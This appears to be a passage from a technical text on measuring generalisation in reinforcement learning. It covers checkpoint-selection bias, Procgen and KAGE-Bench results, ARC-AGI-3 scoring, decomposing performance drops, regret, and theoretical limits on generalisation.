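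Some studies save the policy at regular intervals and report the checkpoint that did best on the test levels. This makes the reported result too high. Suppose an agent's true success rate on new levels stays at 50% throughout training, and we test 20 checkpoints on 100 fresh levels each. Each measured rate has a standard error of 5 points. The highest of the 20 will on average be about 1.9 standard errors above the true rate, so we would report about 59%. The error grows with the number of checkpoints.

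Cherepanov, Zelezetsky and colleagues (2026) test agents on *KAGE-Bench*, a platform-game benchmark in which only the appearance changes between training and evaluation. They test each agent at intervals over 25 million steps, with 128 episodes per test, and record the maximum of each measure separately for the training and evaluation versions. They argue that any single checkpoint would be arbitrary, because performance under a visual change can rise and fall during training and peak at different times in different runs. They describe the maximum as giving "an upper envelope on achievable transfer".

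An agent's best score across checkpoints is a defensible estimate of what it can achieve. Choosing the best score favours the agent, so if that score is still very low on the changed version, the failure is real. But the gap between the best training score and the best evaluation score may not describe any single policy. Suppose one checkpoint completes 90% of training episodes and 40% of evaluation episodes, and a later one completes 70% and 60%. Their gaps are 50 and 10 points, while the gap between the two maxima is 30 points. Someone deploying the agent also could not pick the best checkpoint for new conditions without first testing it in those conditions.

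The standard solution in supervised learning is to make such choices using a third set of examples, called a validation set. Mediratta and her co-authors do this on Procgen, with 200 levels for training, 50 for choosing settings and models, and 100 for the final test. The choice of model depends on the validation levels, so they should count towards the context budget, which makes it 250 levels in this case.

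Hidaoui and colleagues also report results for the best-performing checkpoint, which they tested again over 320 new episodes. Retesting prevents a lucky first measurement from inflating the reported score. However, they do not specify which tasks they used to choose the checkpoint. If they used the test tasks, the new score still benefits from that choice.

### The case for a combined score

The opposing view is that people who use reinforcement learning need a method that both generalises and learns from limited samples. An algorithm that generalises well after ten billion steps is of little use to someone who can run only ten million. Sample efficiency and generalisation can also improve together. Cobbe and colleagues designed Procgen to measure both, and found that larger networks significantly improved both.

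*Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks* (Mohanty, Kolobov and colleagues, 2021) describes the NeurIPS 2020 Procgen competition, which had separate tracks for sample efficiency and generalisation. Teams submitted code, which the organisers used to train agents on the 16 public games and four that the teams had never seen. In both tracks, agents trained for up to 8 million steps and were tested on 1,000 random levels per game. The sample-efficiency track did not limit the number of training levels, whereas the generalisation track allowed 200. The table gives the rank and mean normalised return of four of the ten finalists and the organisers' PPO baseline.

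| Team | Generalisation track (200 levels) | Sample-efficiency track (no limit) | Difference in return |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRI | 1st, 0.608 | 1st, 0.768 | 0.160 |
| MSRL | 2nd, 0.529 | 7th, 0.670 | 0.141 |
| Joao Schapke | 8th, 0.445 | 2nd, 0.734 | 0.290 |
| three_thirds | 10th, 0.369 | 6th, 0.692 | 0.322 |
| Baseline | 11th, 0.200 | 11th, 0.370 | 0.169 |

TRI won both tracks, which supports the idea that one method can do well on both. Below first place, the two rankings had little in common. Their rank correlation over the ten finalists was only about 0.3, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation. Schapke's method was almost the best with unlimited levels, but its score dropped twice as much as MSRL's when levels were limited. MSRL had relied on careful tuning and a penalty on large network weights. The same kind of penalty had already raised test scores in CoinRun.

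The last column compares two separately trained agents on random levels, so it is not a generalisation gap, which compares one agent on two sets of levels. It estimates how much having fewer training levels lowered performance when the number of steps stayed the same, which makes it a small version of the curve over N. The estimate is rough because finalists could enter different code in the two tracks, and because each final score was the best of three trials, which favours methods with erratic results.

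Even the generalisation track measured generalisation and sample complexity together. Mohanty and colleagues explain that they kept the 8-million-step limit there for operational reasons, and each run also had to finish within two hours on one GPU. A slow learner like the one in the invented example would have ranked badly however well it eventually generalised. The track shows which method performs best with 200 levels and 8 million steps, and the ranking might change at 25 million.

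A benchmark can also combine generalisation with sample complexity by letting the agent learn during the test. *Gotta Learn Fast* (Nichol and colleagues, 2018) introduced a benchmark based on the *Sonic the Hedgehog* video games, with separate training and test levels. It is meant for few-shot learning, in which an agent uses its earlier experience to learn a new level from a little practice. As in Meta-World, the score then mixes earlier learning with the speed of new learning. This is realistic, since people also rarely play a new level perfectly on the first attempt, but a good score may come from either source. A zero-shot score on the same test levels, taken before any practice, would help to separate them.

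ARC-AGI-3, a set of small puzzle games, takes the idea further by scoring how efficiently an agent works out a game it has never seen. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) explains that the agent gets no instructions, is never told the goal, and has to discover the rules by acting, over at least six levels that build on one another. The foundation's *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) equates this action efficiency with learning efficiency. The foundation argues that a single measure penalises blind trial and error, rewards agents that need less data and take fewer risks, and allows a direct comparison with people.

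*VISTA* (2026) sets out the official scoring rule. For each level that the agent completes, the score is

S = min(1.15, (h/a)²).

Here a is the number of actions the agent took, and h is the upper-median number among first-time human players who completed the level. If h is 20 and the agent takes 40 actions, it scores 0.25 rather than 0.5. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out that this penalises unguided exploration. An unfinished level scores zero. The first level has weight 1, the second weight 2 and so on. The game score is the weighted average over all levels, but it cannot exceed the weighted share of levels completed. The benchmark score is the average over games, as a percentage.

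This score counts actions during the test, but not how many similar games a developer used in training or how long training took. The foundation believes that earlier versions of the benchmark lost some of their value because models had trained on large numbers of similar puzzles. As evidence, it cites a Gemini 3 model that used the benchmark's numbering of colours, although the prompt had not mentioned it. The foundation now wants private test sets to come from a different distribution than the public examples. *Schema* (2026) lists 25 public games and 110 that the organisers hold back, half of them for the competition.

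A simpler reason intermediate scores are hard to interpret is that agents with different weaknesses can get the same score. In a game with six levels, weighted 1 to 6, the weights add up to 21. An agent that completes the first three levels at human speed and then gets stuck scores 6/21, or 29%. An agent that completes all six but takes 1.87 times as many actions as people on each one also scores 29%, because 1/1.87² is 0.29. The first agent needs to learn how to solve the later levels, and the second needs to explore less. *VISTA* reports total actions next to the score so that readers can distinguish runs with the same result. The number of levels completed would also distinguish these two agents.

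## How is generalisation to a different task measured?

The out-of-task drop is a policy's mean return on held-out instances of the training task minus its mean return on a different task. To keep it apart from the generalisation gap, a researcher needs three averages for the same policy:

- A is the mean return on the training instances.
- B is the mean return on held-out instances of the training task.
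- C is the mean return on the different task.

These are related by the identity

A − C = (A − B) + (B − C).

The policy's total drop in performance from training to the different task, A − C, is the sum of the generalisation gap, A − B, and the out-of-task drop, B − C. This decomposition is simple arithmetic, not a published metric. If a study reports only A and C, we cannot tell whether the policy failed because the task changed or would have failed on new instances of the training task anyway.

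The cart-pole agent in the earlier example averaged 490 steps from its training starts and 300 from new ones. Suppose it averages 220 steps with a longer pole. Its total loss of 270 steps consists of a generalisation gap of 190 and an out-of-task drop of 80. A second agent that averages 310, 300 and 40 steps in the same three tests also loses 270, but its gap is 10 and its drop is 260. More training starts would probably help the first agent. The second already performs almost as well from new starts as from its training starts, so it needs training with different poles.

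Benad and colleagues report an average for each of their three sets of contexts, and these correspond to A, B and C. Each average is the interquartile mean of ten training runs. The identity holds for any three numbers, but interquartile means can discard different runs for each set of contexts, so subtracting one from another does not necessarily give the typical drop of a single agent. Calculating each agent's drop first and then summarising the drops is safer.

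### Wider starting states

Zhang and colleagues tested their Thrower agents out-of-task by multiplying the initial state by a number m. When m = 1, the initial state is unchanged, so that column of the table gives the within-task test score, B. The other columns give C for increasingly wide ranges of initial states. Higher scores are better.

| Training seeds | m = 1 | m = 5 | m = 10 | m = 20 | m = 100 | Drop from m = 1 to m = 100 |
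|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −101.09 | −95.49 | −97.24 | −101.13 | −110.31 | 9.22 |
| 2 | −74.59 | −77.86 | −78.38 | −78.37 | −84.84 | 10.25 |
| 5 | −52.77 | −53.58 | −54.67 | −53.93 | −64.51 | 11.74 |
| 10 | −53.67 | −53.71 | −54.10 | −56.69 | −70.66 | 16.99 |
| 100 | −49.68 | −49.24 | −51.41 | −50.32 | −58.85 | 9.17 |

Zhang and her co-authors conclude that generalisation improves significantly with more training seeds, but the extra seeds raised the agents' scores overall without making them less sensitive to the change in task. Agents trained on 100 seeds score about 51 points higher than agents trained on one, both at m = 1, where the task has not changed, and at m = 100. Between m = 1 and m = 100, the scores of both groups drop by about 9.2 points.

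The two drops are so close partly by luck. The study retested the unchanged task in a separate experiment, where scores differed from the m = 1 column by up to two points. The drop of 17 with ten seeds also suggests that results varied considerably between the few training runs. Still, the table shows no sign that the drop shrinks with more seeds.

Multipliers up to 20 hardly affected performance. The largest drop at m = 20 was 3.8 points, and the agents with one seed did slightly better at m = 5 than on the original task. The original range of starting states was probably so narrow that even a range 20 times as wide contained little that was unfamiliar. The size of a multiplier is therefore a poor measure of how different the task is for the agent.

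### Noisy observations and the meaning of "generalises better"

In the other experiment, Zhang and colleagues kept the original starting states but added Gaussian noise, with mean zero and variance σ², to everything the agent observed during the test.

| Training seeds | σ² = 0 | σ² = 0.1 | σ² = 0.2 | Drop from σ² = 0 to σ² = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −99.1 | −106.0 | −114.8 | 15.7 |
| 2 | −74.4 | −84.8 | −100.0 | 25.6 |
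| 5 | −52.3 | −69.0 | −106.3 | 54.0 |
| 10 | −52.7 | −72.6 | −103.0 | 50.3 |
| 100 | −49.8 | −64.2 | −93.7 | 43.9 |

The paper describes this as a similar trend to the one for starting states, but the drops follow a different pattern. Agents with 100 training seeds lost almost three times as many points as agents with one, but still scored highest under the strongest noise, 21 points above the agents with one seed. The order partly reversed in between, where agents with two seeds outscored those with five or ten.

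Whether the agents with 100 seeds "generalise better" depends on the question. The score under noise is the right measure for choosing a policy to use with a noisy sensor, and more seeds give a better score. To find out whether varied starting states teach a policy to tolerate noise, we should look at how much the score drops when noise is added, and these results give no evidence that they do. The drop is small with one seed, but this doesn't show much tolerance for noise, because those agents scored low even without it.

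One way to allow for this is to calculate the share of its advantage over random play that each agent lost. The result depends on what random play scores. If random play on Thrower earned −120, agents with one seed would have lost 75% of their advantage at σ² = 0.2 and agents with 100 seeds would have lost 63%. If it earned −150, the figures would be 31% and 44%, so the agents with 100 seeds would have lost the larger share. Measuring random play's score would take very little work, since random play ignores its observations and scores the same with or without noise. Wider starting states could change this score, so it would need to be measured for each value of m.

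The drop is least informative when every agent fails. On the image-based version of Acrobot, noise with a variance of 0.002 lowered every agent's score to about −200, regardless of its number of training seeds. The drops ranged from 71 to 117 points only because some agents had started from better scores. With a variance of 0.001, no agent lost more than two points. Testing only one of these noise levels would have shown either almost perfect robustness or complete failure.

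### Fixed, random and extreme physics

Packer, Gao and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, set out the fullest early protocol for out-of-task tests, which they revised in 2019. They varied the physics of six simulated tasks: cart-pole, Mountain Car, Acrobot, a pendulum, and two walking robots called HalfCheetah and Hopper. Each task has a fixed version (D, for deterministic), a random version (R) and an extreme version (E). These are the settings for HalfCheetah:

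| Parameter | Fixed (D) | Random (R) | Extreme (E) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 0.90 | 0.70 to 1.10 | 0.50 to 0.70, or 1.10 to 1.30 |
| Torso density | 1,000 | 750 to 1,250 | 500 to 750, or 1,250 to 1,500 |
| Friction | 0.8 | 0.5 to 1.1 | 0.2 to 0.5, or 1.1 to 1.4 |

In the random (R) and extreme (E) versions, the simulator draws new values for the physics parameters at every reset. R represents conditions in which training is practical, and E represents unusual cases that occur only once the policy is in use. Packer and colleagues chose the ranges by hand so that a policy trained on fixed physics would struggle in R and fail in E.

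The researchers trained agents on each of the three versions and tested them on all three, giving nine pairs. Each pair was labelled with two letters, so DE means training on D and testing on E. Agents trained for 15,000 episodes, and each test ran for 1,000 episodes. The researchers chose the learning rate and similar settings by testing agents on the version they had trained on, so the out-of-task tests did not influence the choice.

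They measured success rates instead of returns. On cart-pole, success means balancing the pole for at least 195 of 200 steps, and the walking robots have to cover 20 metres. A drop in return between B and C could come from the scoring, because a heavier robot uses more energy, which lowers its reward even if it walks just as well. The distance required for success is the same whatever the robot weighs.

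Three scores summarise the results:

- Default is the success rate on DD.
- Interpolation is the success rate on RR.
- Extrapolation is the geometric mean of the success rates on DR, DE and RE, or (DR × DE × RE)^(1/3).

The study compared PPO and A2C, another standard algorithm, with two methods designed for generalisation: the memory-based RL² from the Meta-World results, and EPOpt, which concentrates on the worst episodes (in this study, the lowest-scoring tenth). Both methods need an underlying algorithm, so EPOpt-PPO means EPOpt used with PPO. The table gives success percentages averaged over the six tasks. Recurrent networks have a memory, unlike feed-forward networks.

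| Algorithm | Network | Default | Interpolation | Extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2C | Feed-forward | 78.14 | 76.63 | 63.72 |
| PPO | Feed-forward | 78.22 | 70.57 | 48.37 |
| PPO | Recurrent | 26.51 | 41.03 | 21.59 |
| EPOpt-PPO | Feed-forward | 85.40 | 85.15 | 59.26 |
| RL²-A2C | Recurrent | 45.79 | 46.32 | 33.54 |
| RL²-PPO | Recurrent | 22.22 | 29.93 | 21.36 |

Packer and colleagues concluded that the ordinary algorithms generalised better overall than the specialised ones. One specialised algorithm, EPOpt-PPO, beat plain PPO on all three scores, but EPOpt mostly failed to learn when they combined it with A2C.

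### What the three scores measure

Interpolation is a within-task score with no finite training set. The physics changes at every reset, so A and B differ only by chance and the generalisation gap is about zero by design, as it is with an unlimited supply of CoinRun levels.

PPO's Extrapolation score is 22 points below its Interpolation score, but this gap doesn't measure one policy's out-of-task drop because the two scores describe different policies. Interpolation comes from agents trained on random physics, whereas two of the three components of Extrapolation come from agents trained on fixed physics. The drops for a single policy would be DD − DR and DD − DE for an agent trained on fixed physics, and RR − RE for one trained on random physics. These drops can't be recovered from the Extrapolation score because it combines DR, DE and RE in one number.

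The geometric mean adds another difficulty, because it is zero if any of the three success rates is zero. Success rates of 80%, 60% and 70% have a geometric mean of 69.5, almost the same as their ordinary mean of 70. If the 60% falls to zero, the ordinary mean is 50 but the geometric mean is 0. If it falls only to 1%, which is ten successes in 1,000 episodes, the geometric mean is almost 18. A few lucky episodes can therefore raise the score more than a large improvement elsewhere. This seems to have happened with recurrent PPO on Mountain Car, where Extrapolation has a mean of 15.86 over five runs and a standard deviation of 31.71. Four runs at zero and one at about 79 would produce these figures.

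Averaging over tasks can also hide a failure to learn one of them. PPO with the feed-forward network never succeeded on the fixed pendulum, so its Default and Extrapolation scores there are both zero, while A2C scored 100 and 90. Without the pendulum, PPO's average Extrapolation score rises from 48 to 58, and A2C's falls from 64 to 58. Almost all of A2C's apparent advantage on unfamiliar physics therefore comes from one task that PPO never learned.

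The low scores for RL² have a similar explanation. Packer and colleagues gave it the same 15,000 episodes as the other algorithms, and on most tasks it did not learn a working policy within them, even with fixed physics. Its Extrapolation score therefore partly reflects slow learning. On the pendulum, where RL²-A2C did learn, it scored 100 on Default, 99.8 on Interpolation and 81.8 on Extrapolation. Its recurrent network may also have lowered its scores, since plain PPO did badly with one too.

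Extreme settings can be easier than the default ones. On Mountain Car, where the agent has to drive a weak car up a hill, A2C scored 80 on Default, 84 on Interpolation and 90 on Extrapolation. Many of the extreme settings combine a light car with a strong push, so the car reaches the top in a few steps. One of the nine pairs, EE, can help check for this because it gives the success rate of agents trained directly on the extreme version, but none of the three summary scores uses it.

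Finally, the extreme version moves every parameter out of the training range, so it never tests a robot with unusual friction and ordinary power. *Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination in Contextual World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2025) does test this kind of combination, on tasks with two physical parameters, such as gravity and string length. It uses three tests. Both parameters are inside the training range in the first and outside it in the second, while in the "Mixed" test one is inside and the other is outside.

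### One visual factor at a time

KAGE-Bench (Cherepanov and colleagues, January 2026) goes further in separating the causes of a drop in performance. The agent sees a single image of a platform game and has to move a character 490 units to the right within 500 steps. The game has 93 adjustable settings. Each test pairs a training configuration with an evaluation configuration that usually differs in one visual feature, such as the background or the brightness, though one pair changes both the character's shape and colour.

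If the physics and rewards stay the same, a new appearance can affect the score only by changing which actions the policy chooses in a given situation. Cherepanov and colleagues prove this for policies without memory. If the score falls, the new appearance must be the cause.

The benchmark reports A and C from the identity. The terrain is random, and an agent plays about 50,000 episodes in 25 million steps. If each reset generates new terrain, A is close to B, and almost all of the difference between A and C is out-of-task drop.

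There are 34 pairs in six groups. The researchers trained ten PPO agents on each pair, and the scores are averages of each agent's best result during training. The loss in the table is the fall in success rate as a percentage of the training success rate.

| What changes | Pairs | Success in training | Success in evaluation | Loss of success | Loss of distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character's appearance | 5 | 0.76 | 0.60 | 21.1% | 2.4% |
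| Background | 10 | 0.90 | 0.42 | 53.3% | 30.5% |
| Distracting objects | 6 | 0.81 | 0.56 | 30.9% | 4.0% |
| Lighting effects | 3 | 0.82 | 0.16 | 80.5% | 20.8% |
| Image filters | 9 | 0.83 | 0.11 | 86.8% | 11.7% |
| Colour of the platforms | 1 | 0.86 | 0.32 | 62.8% | 4.0% |

The group averages hide large differences between pairs. In the background group, five pairs lose more than 90% of their success and the other five lose less than 20%, so the average of 53% describes none of them. In all five severe cases, the agents trained against a plain black background. Agents that trained with three background images lost nothing when tested on a fourth. The drop therefore depends on how varied the training was as well as on what changed.

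The result also depends on the measure. When the researchers removed all colour from the image, agents still travelled 87% as far as before, but their success rate fell from 1.00 to 0.02. Most of them presumably got fairly far and ran out of time. A threshold defines success clearly, but it can make a modest loss of performance look like a complete collapse. Distance alone can hide failure, because an agent that always stops just short of the goal has not done the task.

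A policy that always moves right and jumps, without looking at the image, succeeds in 59% of episodes. Changes in appearance cannot affect it, so its out-of-task drop is zero on all 34 pairs. Its success rate is also higher than the trained agents' evaluation average in five of the six groups. However, its return is about −5,000 because each jump carries a 10-point penalty, while the trained agents averaged −1,979 even on their worst pair. Cherepanov and colleagues interpret success and return together because neither alone gives a fair comparison with this policy.

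They also tried several methods for making agents less sensitive to appearance. Three (CURL, DrQ and SVEA) succeeded in only about 1% of training episodes, and the researchers left them out of the comparison. This seems better than giving them a low generalisation score, because testing an agent that has not learned a task cannot show whether its skill transfers. PPO agents trained with random coloured patches over their images did better than ordinary PPO agents on seven of the eight hardest pairs. On the remaining pair, where the platforms change colour, their success rate was 0.04, compared with 0.32 for ordinary PPO.

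### Curves for each factor

A benchmark with dozens of tests needs a summary of its results. The one that condenses them least is a curve for each factor, with the size of the change on the horizontal axis. Cherepanov and colleagues plot such a curve for distracting shapes that look just like the character. As the number of shapes rises from 0 to 11, evaluation success falls steadily, while training success stays the same.

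Their curve for background colours could slope down smoothly even if the agent failed completely on every new colour. The agent trains on black, and the test adds white, red, green and blue one after another, with episodes split equally among the colours so far. An agent that succeeds in 90% of episodes on black and never on any other colour would score 90% with black alone, 45% with two colours, 30% with three and 18% with five. Separate scores for each colour would show this failure.

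Curves are also useful for comparing methods, because they show differences that a single average would hide. *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 algorithms under 220 altered conditions, sorted into four levels by distance from the original setting. For gravity in the walking tasks, the levels are changes of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%. Fourteen of the algorithms are "robust" methods, designed to withstand such changes. Their average advantage over the six standard algorithms was smallest at the most severe level, at 5.1 points, compared with 10.3 at the mildest, on a scale where 0 and 100 are reference scores for each task.

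Levels of different factors are not comparable, however. A 40% change in gravity and a force that opposes the agent's actions have no common unit, so a steeper curve for one factor does not prove that agents are more sensitive to it. A flat curve can also mislead, because it may reflect constant failure rather than robustness, as Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*. They discuss a method called VRL3, which learned tasks for a simulated robot hand with about 90% success but never succeeded after either a mild or a severe change of colours.

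### Averages and worst cases

If a policy has mean return J_k in test condition k, its average return over the conditions is Σ w_k J_k, where the weights w_k add up to 1. This average estimates performance in use if each weight matches how often that condition will occur. In practice nobody knows these frequencies, and the weights depend on how many tests the designers included. Chen and colleagues reduce the problem by averaging in stages, first over the conditions for each factor, then over the factors in each task, and then over tasks. A factor with eight tested values therefore counts no more than one with four.

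The worst case is the lowest J_k. It corresponds to the training objective in much work on robust reinforcement learning, which is to maximise a policy's lowest return over a set of possible environments. This measure is suitable when one bad failure outweighs many good results.

The method that does best on average may not do best in the worst case. Wibowo and colleagues reanalysed results from RL-ViGen, an earlier benchmark in which agents learned to drive on simulated highways from camera images. The tests changed the weather and lighting at three levels of difficulty, or moved the agent to roads with roundabouts and tunnels. The table gives returns for four of the methods.

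| Method | Training | Easy weather | Medium weather | Hard weather | New roads | Average of the four tests | Lowest score | Largest relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SRM | 92.4 | 90 | 63 | 45 | 13 | 52.8 | 13 | 85.9% |
| SVEA | 90.4 | 98 | 65 | 22 | 3.3 | 47.1 | 3.3 | 96.4% |
| PIE-G | 90.1 | 57 | 58 | 22 | 12 | 37.3 | 12 | 86.7% |
| DrQ | 38.4 | 32 | 22 | 23 | 16 | 23.3 | 16 | 58.3% |

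SRM has by far the highest average, and DrQ the highest worst case. On new roads, DrQ scored only three points more than SRM. Its advantage looks much bigger in the last column, which divides each method's loss by its training return, because DrQ's training return was less than half that of the others and it therefore had less return to lose. Wibowo and colleagues therefore warn that a smaller relative loss need not mean a higher score. They had to read the training returns off published graphs, so the percentages are approximate. Because these are training returns, the losses may include a generalisation gap as well as an out-of-task drop.

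The plain average gives weather three times as much weight as roads. Averaging the three weather tests first, then combining the result with the score on new roads, lowers SRM's average from 52.8 to 39.5. The test results are the same and SRM still comes first, but its expected performance looks worse.

A worst-case result is also sensitive to chance. If a policy succeeds exactly half the time in each of 34 conditions and we test it with 100 episodes in each, the lowest measured success rate will on average be about 40%. Choosing the worst condition biases the result downwards, just as choosing the best checkpoint biases it upwards. Testing the chosen condition or checkpoint again with fresh episodes corrects this bias. Retesting does not account for untested conditions, some of which may be worse.

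Tests that change one factor at a time leave out combinations of changes. Chen and colleagues tested the strongest online and offline robust methods under several changes at once, such as altered physics, outside forces and delayed actions for a hopping robot. On that task and on one where a robot arm pushes an object, the combination lowered scores more than any single change did, and both methods fell below half of their original score. The lowest score from a set of single-factor tests can therefore overestimate how well a policy will do when several factors change together.

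## When a score falls on a different task, what has failed?

A drop in return on a different task has at least four possible explanations. The new task may be harder for any agent. The agent may lack information it needs to choose the right action. The training contexts may have allowed several behaviours, only some of which work on the new task. The agent may still be skilled but pursue a goal that matched the intended one only during training. All four can produce the same return but call for different remedies, so researchers need other measurements to tell them apart.

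### A harder task

Suppose an agent completes 80% of a game's ordinary levels and 50% of levels with twice as many enemies. Whether it has lost any skill depends on how well the best possible agent would do. Regret measures the shortfall. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, define the regret of a policy π in a level θ as

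G(π; θ) = max V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ),

where V is expected return and the maximum is over all policies π′. Let B and C again be the agent's mean returns on held-out instances of the training task and on the different task, and let B* and C* be the best attainable returns on each. The out-of-task drop then splits into two parts:

B − C = (B* − C*) + [(C* − C) − (B* − B)].

The first part is the change in difficulty and the second is the rise in regret. If the best attainable rates in the example are 90% and 60%, the agent's regret is 10 points on both tasks and the whole drop comes from difficulty. If both rates are 90%, its regret rises from 10 points to 40 and the whole drop comes from regret.

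Training an agent directly on the new task gives an estimate of the best attainable return, which is unknown in most games. In the altered Amidar games, the agents that Witty and colleagues trained directly on filled segments earned 77% of the normal reward, while the original agent earned about a tenth. Difficulty accounts for roughly 23 of the 90 percentage points that the original agent lost. The same check would be useful for the noisy version of Thrower, because noise that hides the goal's exact position probably makes the task harder for any agent. Training an agent with the noise would show how much of the drop was avoidable.

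A reference agent that has learned poorly makes the new task look harder than it is and the tested agent look better. Abdel Sadek and colleagues met a similar problem when they used regret to choose training levels. In their small mazes, they could calculate the best return exactly with a graph algorithm. As an alternative, they used the highest return achieved so far on each level. This worked badly in a game of keys and chests, where levels with few chests rarely gave a high return by chance, so the estimates were probably too low. Some of their test levels also had no solution, so they used agents trained only on the test distribution as a guide to the highest return one could expect.

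### No single policy fits both tasks

A reference agent may do well on the new task even though no single agent could do well on both that task and the training task. Irpan and Song (2019), in *The Principle of Unchanged Optimality in Reinforcement Learning Generalization*, argue that a benchmark should rule this out by ensuring that at least one policy is optimal on every training and test task. They point out that supervised learning satisfies the equivalent condition automatically, because a picture cannot be correctly labelled both "dog" and "cat".

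Their main example is a change of gravity for a simulated robot that observes only the positions and velocities of its joints. Gravity affects acceleration, which a single observation of this kind doesn't reveal. A spacecraft 10 metres above the ground and falling at 10 metres per second illustrates the problem. To come to rest at the surface with steady braking, it has to slow down by 5 m/s every second, and its engine must also cancel gravity, so the engine has to supply 14.8 m/s² on Earth and 6.6 m/s² on the Moon. A policy that sees only height and speed must choose the same thrust in both places. If it held the Moon's thrust on Earth, the craft would hit the ground at almost 13 m/s. If it held Earth's thrust on the Moon, the craft would stop about 6 metres up and start to climb.

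A policy that keeps correcting its thrust might land safely in both places without being optimal in either. Irpan and Song accept that such a compromise may be good enough in practice. But part of the policy's regret then comes from what it cannot observe, and a better learning algorithm would not remove that part.

They describe two remedies, which are to give the policy the hidden parameter as an extra input or to give it a history of observations and actions from which to infer the parameter. To test whether missing information caused the drop in score, a researcher can train one agent on both tasks with the parameter as an input and another on both tasks without it, then compare them with agents that specialise in one task. If only the informed agent matches the specialists, missing information is the cause. Both tasks have to be in the training set, because an agent trained only on Earth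 would see the same gravity value in every episode and could not learn how to use it.

Zhang's training seeds satisfy the principle, because a policy that is optimal from every starting state is optimal for each seed. New background textures usually satisfy it too, because they don't change the right action, unless the visual change erases something the agent needs to see.

### Training that leaves the right behaviour open

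An agent can also have all the information it needs without having learned to use it. Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021), in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, give the example of a robot zookeeper that has to find the otters in a zoo it has never visited. It can look through the enclosure windows, which works 95% of the time in any zoo, or it can read a hand-drawn map that always marks the right enclosure. In the training zoos it can learn to read every map perfectly, so standard algorithms teach it to rely on maps. If it then misreads more than 5% of new maps, it would do better looking through the windows.

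Unchanged optimality holds in this example because a policy that reads every map correctly is optimal in every zoo. But a limited number of training maps doesn't determine how to read the others.

A partially observable MDP, or POMDP, is a decision problem in which the agent cannot observe the full state. Ghosh and colleagues show that limited training turns even a fully observable problem into one of these, which they call the epistemic POMDP. Let D be the evidence from the training contexts, and P(M | D) the probability, given that evidence, that M is the true environment. In the epistemic POMDP, each episode takes place in an environment drawn from P(M | D), and the agent doesn't know which. If the assumptions behind P are correct, the policy's expected test return is

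J(π) = E[J_M(π)], with M drawn from P(M | D),

where J_M(π) is its return in environment M. The policy that maximises this average can take actions that are not optimal in any of the possible environments. Looking through windows is an example, since going straight to the marked enclosure would be better in every zoo.

In one experiment, an agent had to name the item of clothing in a photograph. It lost a point for each wrong guess and kept guessing until it was right. An agent trained with DQN, a standard algorithm, always gave the same answer to the same image, so if its first guess was wrong, it repeated the mistake. Two modified agents did as well as the DQN agent in training and better on new images. One guessed at random after a first mistake, and the other worked through the labels from most to least likely.

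Suppose the evidence gives a new image a 60% chance of being a shirt, 30% a coat and 10% a dress. The agent has 20 guesses and loses a point for each wrong one. If it always answers "shirt", it loses 0.4 × 20 = 8 points on average. If it tries the labels from most to least likely, it loses 0.3 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.5 points. An agent without memory cannot keep track of its guesses, so it does best by choosing at random, with probabilities proportional to the square roots of the three chances. It then loses about 1.7 points. This may help explain why Keshari's agents in miner scored so much higher on new levels when they sampled their actions.

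On Procgen, Ghosh and colleagues trained four policies on overlapping subsets of the 200 training levels, penalised them for disagreeing, and combined them into one. The combined policy outscored PPO on new levels in three of four games and matched it in the fourth. When they cut the training set to 50 mazes, PPO's test return fell during training to below that of the untrained policy.

A researcher can test this explanation by adding training contexts while keeping the number of steps fixed. If the score on the new task rises towards the reference agent's, the original contexts were too few or too alike. The added contexts have to vary in the right way, since more zoos with the same style of map won't prepare the robot for another style. The researcher can also train several agents from different initial weights and compare their actions on the new task. If they score equally well in training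 but act differently on the new task, training did not determine what to do there. If they act alike, that is weaker evidence that it did, because agents with the same kind of network may share a bias.

### Similar tasks and intractable generalisation

More training may not be a practical solution even when the tasks are similar. Malik, Li and Ravikumar (2021), in *When Is Generalizable Reinforcement Learning Tractable?*, studied how many queries an algorithm needs to find a policy that does well on average over a family of environments. A query reveals the result of one action in one state. Episodes last H steps, and the return always lies between 0 and 1. Their condition for similar environments, Weak Proximity, has four parts:

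- All environments have the same states and actions.
- The reward for the same action in the same state differs by at most ξ_r between environments.
- The probabilities of the next state differ by at most ξ_tr in total variation distance, which is the largest difference in the probability of any set of next states.
- One policy comes within α of the best possible return from the starting state in every environment.

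They proved that generalisation can still be intractable. In their worst-case family, the transitions are identical and deterministic, one policy is perfectly optimal from the start in every environment (α = 0), and the rewards differ by an amount on the order of 1/H. Each environment is easy to solve on its own, and the algorithm can query any state directly. To have an even chance of finding a policy whose average return is within 1/4 of the best linear policy's, any algorithm needs on the order of

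min(|A|^H, 2^d)

queries, where |A| is the number of actions and d is the number of features that describe a state and action. With two actions, 50 steps and at least 50 features, this is about 10¹⁵, leaving aside constant factors.

The difficulty is in finding the one route, among the |A|^H possible routes in the tree, that works in every task. A robot could face a simpler version of the problem if each task had several acceptable goals but only one was common to all tasks. It could quickly learn to reach some goal in any one task and still fail in the next.

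This is a worst-case result and doesn't show that ordinary games or robot tasks have such a structure. A difference of 1/H is also larger than it sounds, because the total return over H steps is at most 1, so the average reward per step can't exceed 1/H.

Malik and colleagues also found conditions that make the problem tractable. The first, Strong Proximity, requires the shared policy to be close to optimal from every state, including states it would never reach from the start. If the environments also share deterministic transitions, an algorithm can find a good policy with only polynomially many queries, however much the rewards differ.

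These results limit how well a distance between tasks can predict transfer. A classical result, the Simulation Lemma, says that for any policy π and two environments in the family,

|V₁(π) − V₂(π)| ≤ H(ξ_r + ξ_tr).

When two tasks have identical transitions, the difference between their rewards limits the out-of-task drop. Over 100 steps, if the rewards differ by at most 0.0001 per step, no policy's return can change by more than 0.01. If they differ by up to 0.01, the limit is 1, which is the whole range of returns, so it rules nothing out.

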